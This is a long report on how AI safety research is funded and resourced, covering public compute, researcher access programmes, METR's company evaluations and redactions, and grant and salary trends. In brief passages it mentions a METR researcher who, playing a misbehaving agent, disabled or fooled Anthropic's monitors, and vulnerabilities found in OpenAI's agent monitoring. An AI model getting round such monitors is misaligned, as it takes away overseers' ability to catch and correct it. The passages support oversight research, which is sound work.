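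Nonprofits and universities can apply to the NAIRR Pilot if they are based in the US. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* also lists government agencies and startups as eligible. Under the open call that began in May 2024, applicants who applied by the 15th of a month were due a decision by the end of that month, and awards lasted 12 months. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for the first call limited applications to three pages. If its application succeeds, a safety nonprofit that would otherwise spend $50,000 on chips could save its donors that money with a few days' writing. NAIRR Pilot slides from spring 2025 showed 350 approved projects and more than 600 requests, some of which may still have been pending.

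In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money pays for a national portal, training, user support and coordination between the organisations that supply the machines. The award averages $7 million a year, or about $19,000 per team if the centre serves as many teams a year as the pilot did.

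The centre makes existing resources easier to use but doesn't add many chips. FedScoop reported that NSF pays for it from its normal budget, and that Biden administration officials had expected a full NAIRR to need significant funding. Much of the supply of chips therefore depends on the partners. A cloud company that can rent out every chip it owns gives up more by donating one, so private contributions could shrink during a shortage, when researchers most need them.

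In August 2026, NSF also announced a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs that states, universities, companies and philanthropists would set up together. At the price the University of Utah paid for its cluster, $100 million would buy about 3,700 high-end GPUs, but the programme also has to pay for data and training. A philanthropist who funds AI safety could offer to pay for part of a hub in return for guaranteed computing time for safety researchers.

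Some smaller programmes give out credits instead of running machines. The Connecticut AI Alliance offers computing credits, and Stanford offers grants of Google Cloud credit. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) checked the public terms of ten academic access programmes, including these two and NAIRR. Six didn't specify how long access would last, and seven published nothing about how much researchers used it or what they achieved.

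University review can also delay the use of an award. Lavinda won a free AI workspace with 25 places for a research team, but university policy required a review even of free tools. Lavinda requested one and had received only an automatic ticket number 18 days later. This is a single case, reported by the person waiting, and some universities have clear procedures. Still, a count of awards will include teams that have not yet run anything.

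### British and Swiss machines

Britain and Switzerland have built large national supercomputers for AI. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. British researchers apply for time on it through public calls.

A Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that all Swiss universities would soon share 1,000 H100s, but when the researchers checked, they found the number was 10,000. The US would need nearly 400,000 to match that per person. A doctoral student in Zurich may therefore be able to run experiments that a student at a richer American university cannot, provided the project wins time on the shared GPUs.

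### How much goes to safety research

NAIRR's first call favoured "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and Dillon (2024) listed testing and evaluating AI systems first among the goals. That round supported 35 projects, 27 of them on NSF-funded machines, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. The open call that followed covered AI research in general.

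NSF's two-year review doesn't give the share of projects that concern safety, but two of the five projects it describes are close to the subject. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, will let researchers examine the internal computations of large models on shared machines, which could help the many academics whose own clusters are too small for such models. The other three projects were about farm pests, cancer treatment and untying knots. NSF chose all five as success stories, so two in five is surely far above the true share.

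NAIRR has supported an average of about 360 teams and educators a year. About one in six would have to work on safety to match the 63 projects on the Center for AI Safety's cluster in 2023, though NAIRR projects may be much larger or smaller. NAIRR, Britain and Switzerland don't appear to publish how much of their public computing goes to safety work. Public machines could save safety donors a good deal of money, but without those figures donors can't tell how much they already save.

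## Programmes that give outside researchers access to frontier models

Free public computing helps researchers study open-weight models. It is much less useful for studying the best closed models, because the companies that own them decide what kind of access outsiders get, and therefore what research they can do.

### Levels of access

| What the researcher gets | What it allows | What it leaves out |
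|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | Testing how a released model behaves | Why it behaves that way |
| Free API credits | The same tests, at no cost | The same |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Measuring what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How well the safeguards work |
| Fine-tuning through the API | Testing whether more training brings out hidden abilities or removes good behaviour | What the training changed inside the model |
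| Internal parameters | Finding and altering the patterns behind a behaviour | How the company trained the model and uses it |
| Confidential company information | Studying training, monitoring and unreleased models | Whatever the company declines to show |

Safeguards make ordinary API tests hard to interpret. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have helped. Testers can find that out with a version that doesn't refuse, but they also need the finished product to check whether its safeguards hold. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final set-up of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI was under no obligation to act on the institute's findings.

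To fine-tune a model through an API, a researcher uploads examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. The researcher can prompt the copy but never sees its weights. The company can also reject examples that break its rules, which is a problem for researchers who want to train a model to behave badly so they can test remedies on it.

Some professors get round these limits by working at a company one day a week or taking long leave. Gil and Jha note that this gives the professors access to large clusters and proprietary models, but they often cannot publish what they do there. They return with a better idea of which results are possible at scale, which may help them choose projects, but other researchers cannot build on the unpublished work.

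### Free credits

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 of API credits through its Researcher Access Program. The credits work with any of its publicly available models and expire after 12 months. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the program is open to people at universities and other research organisations, and to nonprofits that do research, in countries where OpenAI offers its API.

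A $1,000 award is ample for some experiments. At the $5 per million tokens used earlier, a team could run 500 scenarios of 2,000 tokens each 20 times for about $100. But a single attempt at a 200-step agent task also costs about $100, so the award would pay for only ten of the 300 attempts needed for the agent evaluation described earlier.

OpenAI reviews applications only in March, June, September and December, and the credits usually arrive four to six weeks after a review. Someone who applies just after the March review may wait until July or August, and by then a newer model could have replaced the one they wanted to study. At $400,000 a year, a technical researcher costs about $200 an hour, so a nonprofit loses money if the researcher spends more than five hours on an application. The programme makes more sense for a student with no budget.

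Some awards have been larger than the current $1,000 limit. In *Researcher Access Program application*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one applicant describes winning $5,000 of credits that had not arrived several weeks later. The applicant says they received only automatic replies to their questions. This is one person's complaint, and the limit may be more recent than the award.

OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before applying, and its usage policies still apply to their research. It lists interpretability among the subjects it wants to support, although API credits don't suit most of that work.

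Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also offers free API credits for safety and alignment research. It doesn't include access to unreleased or experimental models, because the programme handles too many people. For other sciences, Anthropic's AI for Science programme offered up to $20,000 in credits per project when it opened in 2025, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). That would pay for about 200 attempts at the agent task.

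R&D World reported that OpenAI separately offers academics free use of ChatGPT, with training and support. This may save them time on programming and writing, but a chat window is poorly suited to running the same test thousands of times.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship is worth far more per person. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reported that fellows receive a $3,850 weekly stipend for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for compute and other research costs. The stipend comes to a little over $65,000, and the full package to about $125,000 per fellow.

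The stipend is about $200,000 a year, the same as the technical salary in the earlier example of a researcher-year. The research budget is $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, which is three times the compute budget in that example. At October's average rental price, it would rent seven or eight H100s around the clock.

Anthropic employees also mentor the fellows. Applicants need to program fluently in Python, work full time and have the right to work in the US, Britain or Canada, but they don't need publications. Anthropic expects each fellow to produce something public, such as a paper, and more than 80% of the first cohort did.

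Anthropic's fellows programme has become less focused on safety. Anthropic originally planned to have 10 to 15 fellows spend six months on AI safety research. It now runs several four-month cohorts a year with five tracks, including reinforcement learning and machine learning systems. Some of that work may mainly make models more capable.

The programme also helps Anthropic recruit. In previous cohorts, 25 to 50% of fellows received a full-time job offer from the company. The programme provides some research and training that donors don't have to fund, but Anthropic may already have made offers to the fellows nonprofits most want to hire.

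### Public grants and shared models

The UK AI Security Institute funds whole projects. When it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, it offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, which, unlike API credits, can pay salaries. At $1.30 to the pound, the largest grant is worth $1.3 million, or a little over three researcher-years at $400,000 each. Projects could also apply for a share of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits.

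The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service at Northeastern University, makes it cheaper to study the inner workings of large open-weight models. Researchers send code that reads or changes a model's computations while it produces an answer, and the service returns the results. Renting the two servers that a trillion-parameter model needs would cost about $44 an hour at October's average price, or $4,400 for 100 hours. Many users can share one running copy, so each can avoid most of that cost.

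A frontier company could set up a similar service for its own models, letting outsiders submit experiments without getting a copy of the weights. The company would have to check that the results didn't reveal too much about the model. Building the service would take engineering work, but researchers could then use frontier models to study questions they can now study only on open-weight models.

### What METR saw inside the companies

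In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access that companies don't sell. For a pilot assessment covering 16 February to 16 March, each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes what else the companies shared, including confidential information about how they used and monitored AI agents and how fast their models were improving.

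METR needed more than access to the models to judge whether a company could catch a misbehaving agent by reading its written reasoning. The answer depends partly on whether the model's design allows it to reason at length without writing, and partly on whether the company trained the reasoning to look readable. An outsider with an API account could hardly determine either. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR used information about the models' architecture for the first question and the companies' own statements for the second.

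A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. They can do roughly the same with a current model.

METR then spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list of this data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

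This time METR did not test the unreleased models. It had not asked to and was not given the chance, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

The work took a little over half a researcher-year, or roughly $350,000 at the earlier estimate of $653,000 per METR researcher-year. Many donors could afford that, but even with ten times as much money they could not have obtained the data without Anthropic's agreement.

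Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

### Who decided what the public could read

The four companies in the pilot could redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves in METR's public report, but they had no right to approve the report itself. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

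Anthropic had more power over a smaller review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could redact any part of their review or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to the company's comments. The review relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written, so the company probably had little reason to object.

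The assessment of research speed, published in November, was much more sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, basing this partly on an analysis of benchmark scores. The public could check that analysis, but not the intermediate measures, the estimates of progress in algorithms, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed these in a table so that readers would at least know what was missing.

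The public still learned something it wouldn't have known otherwise. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, as Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

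White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report. White argued that the details could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that this risk was a reason not to publish the details but didn't prevent Anthropic from sharing them confidentially. The committee wants a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the report.

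Byrne's argument is stronger, because a confidential copy would help competitors only if somebody leaked it. But the committee would need technical advisers to make much use of the copy, and few people with the right skills work outside the frontier companies and evaluators.

### Whether access makes critics dependent

An evaluator that needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR admits that this influenced the pilot. It let companies leave silently, rarely contested redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. One reader commented that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need the evaluations.

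METR relies on donations. Companies give it access and free tokens, but it was not paid for the Anthropic assessment, so the pressure doesn't come from fees. Donations can replace a company's money, but an evaluator still needs the company to cooperate.

Job offers create another conflict of interest. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Given what Anthropic pays, similar conflicts will probably arise again.

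Confidentiality also makes mistakes harder to catch. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing. Their colleagues know it by a code name and can't easily criticise the work.

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a risk report from the company did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR more access after the May review, so an evaluator that criticises a company doesn't always lose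 its access.

METR's dependence seems to have affected which questions it could pursue more than what it concluded. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion. A company can let an evaluator criticise its reasoning while keeping the evaluator away from more embarrassing subjects.

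The main argument for these arrangements is that outsiders can't study some questions without them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities that nobody could have discovered by using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

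Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, and that investigators should publish enough of their evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. This would also expose weak evaluators, so companies would gain less by choosing friendly ones. The redacted November assessment falls well short of that standard of disclosure.

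Donors can reduce the problem by also paying for work that needs no special access. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models. Another team with a large enough API budget could run similar tests, and the model's developer would have no right to edit the results. Such tests cannot show what a company's models were doing before release, but they make it harder for a company to punish an evaluator by cutting off access.

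### Legal protection for outside testers

Even researchers who use only public models can lose their access. Those who study misuse have to make requests that are forbidden to ordinary users, and these can look just like an attack. OpenAI's programme for researchers doesn't exempt them from the company's usage policies. A researcher whose account is suspended by mistake can appeal through the help centre, but OpenAI reviews its own decision.

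In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules on reporting what they find. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, a company could let universities or another independent body decide who qualifies, and offer a fair way to appeal.

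A company gives up little by promising not to sue researchers, and the promise mostly relieves their fear of legal action. A promise not to suspend their accounts is harder to keep, because companies rely on automatic suspensions when staff can't examine every suspicious request, and a company could still be criticised if an approved researcher caused harm. Approving researchers in advance seems the best compromise, although it would favour people at well-known institutions over independent testers, who also often find serious flaws.

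This could be a cheap way for donors to get more research. A lawyer who negotiates good terms with one company helps everybody who tests its models, whereas a grant for API use helps one team. But these protections would not give anyone access to unreleased models or a right to confidential information.

### Moving a company's own compute to safety

Companies could also do more safety research themselves. Gan's model, from November 2026, describes a frontier company that shifts some of its compute to safety, taking it either from customers or from research that makes models more capable. This work would happen inside the company and would not give nonprofits chips or access.

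In an invented example, a company uses 60% of its compute to serve customers, 35% for capability research and 5% for safety, and wants to double the safety share. Taking the extra 5 points from customers cuts the service by about 8%, which reduces revenue and leaves less money for chips next year, while capability research continues at the same pace. Taking them from capability research cuts that research by about 14%. This protects current revenue and gives safety researchers more time with each generation of models, but the company may fall behind its rivals.

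The case for moving compute from capability research to safety research is stronger if the aim is to keep safety work ahead of the models, though it weakens if a less careful competitor would take the lead. Either way, the extra compute helps only if the company's safety researchers have good experiments to run with it.

Donors can't pay for such a shift directly, but they can fund people who press companies to promise one, or who check whether a company has kept its promise. Those checking would need better access than METR got in 2026, since Anthropic stopped it from examining how compute was divided between safety and capabilities.

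## Grant records: what larger budgets bought

Donors decide how much money nonprofits have for people and compute, and the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has raised that amount quickly. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

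The head of this programme says it is hurrying because AI may transform society within a few years and because new donors may soon arrive with more money than existing organisations could use well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so on this view a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years.

### What the totals count

The yearly totals are amounts promised, which grantees often spend over several years. If grantees spent each year's commitments in three equal yearly parts, starting in the year of the promise, they would spend about $506 million in 2026, half of what Coefficient Giving commits that year.

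Redwood Research's tax filings show how much a nonprofit's income and spending can differ in a single year. Redwood studies how AI models might pretend to share their developers' goals, and how to keep such models under control. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, it took in $13.9 million in 2021, its first year, and spent $2.3 million. In 2024 it took in $22,060 and spent $2.9 million, nearly all of it from savings, so its income that year is a poor measure of how much work it did.

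Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025, according to *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), a recruitment post by a member of the team. The $1 billion for 2026 also covers security and fieldbuilding, so the 25-fold difference between it and the $40 million does not measure growth in technical grants. In May, lukeprog forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from a single partner, Good Ventures. That forecast overlaps with the later figure, so adding the two would count some grants twice.

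Other announced sums are much smaller. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant programme, is worth £30 million, or about $39 million, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution to the programme in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that FAR.AI received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main contributors. Adding funders' totals to grantees' totals would therefore count some of the money twice.

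### The large grants of 2026

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026. Three of its AI grants that year add up to about $298 million, roughly 30% of the expected total.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research. Resolution started in June, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July. The base funding is $108 million. Resolution gets the other $52 million, about a third of the grant, only if it meets hiring targets and needs the compute, according to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*.

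Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, gets $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years.

Epoch AI's grant allows a rough check on costs. If the new grant is between 2 and 2.5 times the old total, yearly funding has risen from about $7–8.5 million to $22.7 million, or 2.7 to 3.3 times. Coefficient Giving says that Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. If capacity exactly triples, each unit costs between 11% less and 11% more than before, so most of the extra money is buying more work. But Epoch AI has other income, its funding was probably above the four-year average by the end of that period, and "capacity" could mean many things.

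Some of the new money pays for things other than research. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI planned to spend part of the money committed to it on fellowships for more than 20 people a year, a third annual workshop, and a new technical governance team. Dividing its budget by its number of researchers would therefore overstate the cost of each researcher.

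Resolution's first researchers were already working on AI safety. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and two other founders came from its alignment team. Four more researchers came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving already supported. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants Coefficient Giving made under its old name, Open Philanthropy, includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses. More staff from both places followed. An existing group that studies the theory of intelligent agents also joined, and announced the move in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.

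These moves increased Resolution's headcount without increasing the field's. The recruits may get more done together, with more compute, and their old employers may find good replacements. Until it replaces them, the UK institute is without some of the people who ran its grant programme. The number of Resolution's later recruits who come from outside AI safety is a better measure of what the $160 million adds.

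### Splitting a bigger budget into its parts

The earlier formula for a researcher-year also shows how a nonprofit's budget can grow:

**spending = researchers × (pay and benefits + compute per researcher + overheads per researcher)**

If a nonprofit's spending doubles, it may have twice as many researchers, or the same number at twice the cost per researcher because pay rose or each one uses more compute.

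Coefficient Giving is deliberately raising the cost per researcher. It encourages strong grantees to consider "larger budgets for compute" and "higher salaries to compete for top talent". A grantee that follows this advice will get fewer researchers per million dollars, but the funder evidently expects those researchers to be more capable or better equipped.

### Redwood in 2022 and 2026

Redwood has published enough about its pay to allow a rough estimate of how its new budget is divided. In August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Redwood of $10.7 million over 18 months, or $7.1 million a year. The 2026 grant is worth at least $35 million a year, 4.9 times as much.

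ProPublica lists five members of Redwood's technical staff who earned between $212,252 and $384,872 in 2022, about $291,000 on average. For 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* lists research jobs at $350,000–850,000. The table uses the bottom, middle and top of that range.

The other figures are assumptions. Benefits are 30% of salary and overheads are $80,000 per researcher throughout, as in the earlier examples. Compute is $60,000 per researcher in 2022. In 2026 it is $60,000 in the low case, $192,000 in the middle case (enough to rent eight H100s all year at October's average price) and $1 million in the high case (about 42 H100s). The calculation also assumes that the grant is Redwood's whole budget, that all of it goes to research, and that Redwood spends it evenly. Nothing is adjusted for general inflation.

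| | 2022 | 2026, low | 2026, middle | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $291,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Salary and benefits | $378,000 | $455,000 | $780,000 | $1,105,000 |
| Compute | $60,000 | $60,000 | $192,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of a researcher-year | $518,000 | $595,000 | $1,052,000 | $2,185,000 |
| Researchers the grant pays for | 14 | 59 | 33 | 16 |
| Growth in researchers since 2022 | | 4.3 times | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |

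In the middle case, a budget 4.9 times as large pays for 2.4 times as many researchers. Higher pay makes each researcher 1.8 times as expensive, and extra compute adds another 14% to that cost. Nearly all the new money goes to hiring more researchers in the low case. In the high case, it pays for hardly any additional researchers, though each one has far more compute.

The 2022 column may understate or overstate the number of researchers. Tax filings name only the best-paid staff, so the typical researcher probably earned less than $291,000. At a salary of $200,000, the 2022 grant would have paid for 18 researchers, and the middle case gives only 1.9 times as many in 2026. But Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups. If a third of the 2022 grant went to the office, the rest paid for about nine researchers, and the middle case gives 3.6 times as many.

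Total spending per employee is a poor substitute for this calculation. Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists 38 employees and $12.8 million of expenses for 2022, or $336,000 per employee. That figure includes office staff as well as researchers, and the tax form counts anyone employed at any point in the year. The 2024 filing is even harder to use because its wages would barely cover three people. Redwood must have spent much of the remaining $2.2 million outside its own payroll, possibly including on researchers it paid in other ways.

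In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood that totalled $9.42 million. Under the same assumptions, that sum would have paid for about 18 researcher-years at the 2022 cost, and would pay for about nine at the middle cost for 2026. Resolution's $160 million would pay for about 309 researcher-years at the 2022 cost and 152 at the middle 2026 cost, or 103 if it receives only the base funding.

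### How much of the increase is price

The filings also show the pay of two people who stayed at Redwood from 2022 to 2024. Ryan Greenblatt's pay rose by 8% in 2023, to $314,931, and stayed the same in 2024, the first year the filings list Greenblatt as chief scientist. Buck Shlegeris, listed as Michael Shlegeris, earned about $272,000 to $274,000 in each of the three years. US consumer prices rose by about 7% between 2022 and 2024, so in real terms Greenblatt's pay was roughly flat and Shlegeris's fell.

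Both probably value the work highly and would have been among the last to leave for more money. A recruit weighing a company's offer costs more. The bottom of Redwood's 2026 pay range is 11% above Greenblatt's 2024 pay, and the middle is 91% above it. The range covers several levels of experience, so Redwood may also be paying for more senior people than before.

Redwood's range is identical to the $350,000–850,000 listed in an advert for an Anthropic safety job, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*. Anthropic's staff also get shares, so Redwood matches only the cash. Still, the match is unusually direct evidence that a donor-funded group is basing its pay on a frontier company's. Redwood's range is also well above METR's, which started at about $286,000 for technical staff in March.

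Pay for support staff seems to have risen too. In an undated advert from when it ran Constellation, Redwood Research offered operations staff $100,000–170,000. In 2026 it advertised for someone to lead "people operations" at $200,000–250,000 and for an IT administrator at $250,000–300,000. The newer jobs may be more senior, and an IT administrator at an AI safety group has to protect sensitive research. But if support staff cost much more than they did, $80,000 per researcher is too little for overheads in 2026, and the grant will pay for fewer researchers than the table shows.

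The biggest uncertainty is how fast Redwood can hire. MATS's *Redwood Research* names at least five technical staff besides Greenblatt and Shlegeris, and 80,000 Hours puts the whole organisation at ten people or fewer, though that figure may be out of date. If Redwood started with ten researchers and hired at a steady pace, it would need 56 by the end of the second year to average 33, the middle-case figure.

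If it averaged 15 researchers instead and paid them the middle salary, it would have about $1.5 million a year left for each researcher's compute, enough to rent about 60 H100s around the clock. A grant meant for both people and compute could therefore go mostly to compute, or take more than two years to spend.

### The claim that impact per dollar held steady

Coefficient Giving's technical team gave away 3.5 times as much in 2025 as in 2024, while growing from one grant investigator to three. Mendel wrote that "the distribution of impact per dollar" had "stayed about the same", meaning that the team had roughly tripled the money going both to its best grants and to those it only just approved. If this is right, the extra $100 million went to projects about as good as those funded by the first $40 million.

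Mendel's explanation is plausible. With so few people looking for projects, the team had probably missed many good ones in 2024, so it could expand without lowering its standards. Grantmakers also spend much of their time helping researchers plan something bigger. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of compute for one experiment. After several conversations, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million, and they later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software does what it should.

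Gross and Agrawal say they would probably not have been as ambitious without the grant. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group of startups. The valuation shows that investors saw promise in the company, but not how much it has done for AI safety. Theorem is also a single success that the grantmaker chose to describe.

The team that made the grants judged their impact per dollar itself, in a post inviting people to join the team. Mendel gives no scores, method or independent comparison. A colleague agreed in a comment on the post, crediting Mendel with funding dozens of capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If so, the grants increased the supply of researchers, which also helps hold pay down. Another commenter, who had been critical of the funder, thought most of its grantmakers did not understand the hardest parts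 of alignment. Someone with that view would rate many of the same grants lower.

It was also too early to know, since few projects funded in 2025 could have produced much by that November. Coefficient Giving's chief executive recalls in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* that high-impact early grants, including those to MATS, didn't always look especially promising at first. Ratings made at the time of a grant can therefore underrate some of the best grants and presumably overrate others.

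Even an accurate rating would reveal little about prices, because it combines two things:

**impact per dollar = value of a researcher-year ÷ cost of a researcher-year**

If the cost of a year of work rises by 30% and the funder's estimate of impact per dollar stays the same, the funder must think that each year of work has become 30% more valuable. It could easily think so if the researchers are better, if they have more compute, or if the same work seems more urgent because powerful AI looks closer. A funder that becomes more worried about AI will tend to rate all its safety grants higher, so its estimates of impact per dollar could stay the same even after a large increase in pay.

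A minimum standard can also hide a price increase. Suppose a funder requires at least 2 points of impact per million dollars, and two equally large projects score 3 and 2.2, an average of 2.6. If costs rise by 25%, their scores fall to 2.4 and 1.76, and the funder rejects the second project. Nobody rates the rejected project, so the average falls by only 8%, to 2.4, even though both projects' scores fell by 20%.

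Mendel wrote the post before the large grants of 2026 and before the funder publicly encouraged higher salaries, so the claim can't show whether a dollar committed to Resolution or Redwood in 2026 does as much as one committed in 2024. Once the projects have finished, outside researchers could test this by comparing a sample of grants from both years without knowing their dates or sizes.

### Whether the funder is accepting higher costs

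A less favourable reading of the same records is that a funder with $1 billion to commit and too few staff has become less careful about what it pays. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. lukeprog explained in May that staff could not look into each grantee's new funding needs every few months. Approving one very large budget may therefore be easier than arguing over salaries and returning to the grant the next year.

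A nonprofit that expects its main funder to welcome a more ambitious plan has little reason to offer a $300,000 salary when $400,000 would make hiring easier. Hiring targets can make this worse. If Resolution had to recruit 50 people to receive $52 million (an invented figure), each recruit would bring in about $1 million on top of any research they did. Resolution would then have reason to outbid another nonprofit for someone who would be almost as useful there.

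Smaller groups that have to compete with Redwood's minimum of $350,000 would bear part of the cost. Their donors may then conclude that AI companies have made research expensive, when another donor is also partly responsible.

There is also evidence against this reading. Coefficient Giving says it still expects to reject many good proposals and that it puts impact ahead of moving money. It made a third of Resolution's grant conditional, as a funder worried about waste would. Its support for Redwood has gone down as well as up, with Open Philanthropy recommending $5.3 million in 2023 after $10.7 million in 2022. A funder that accepted whatever its grantees cost would be unlikely to cut its support for one so sharply.

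Even paying someone $600,000 a year can be good value if they would otherwise make Anthropic's models more capable, but it achieves much less if they come from METR or the UK institute. Job adverts look the same in both cases, so a funder needs to ask grantees where new staff worked before.

Some of the new grants avoid this problem by bringing in people from other fields. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few of these mathematicians have been candidates for jobs at Redwood or METR. If the institute succeeds, it will add safety researchers without taking them from other safety groups, although AI companies will also be able to hire them.

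## Measurements of AI doing research work

A nonprofit that cannot find enough researchers can give some of the work to AI agents and pay by the token. METR already uses agents heavily. In METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI companies give METR tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so donors don't pay for all of this use. Most nonprofits have to buy their own tokens. How much research they get for the money depends on which tasks the agents can finish and how long people spend checking the results.

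### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR's best-known measure of AI agents is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Testers give the model a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, and rate each task by how long the people took. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

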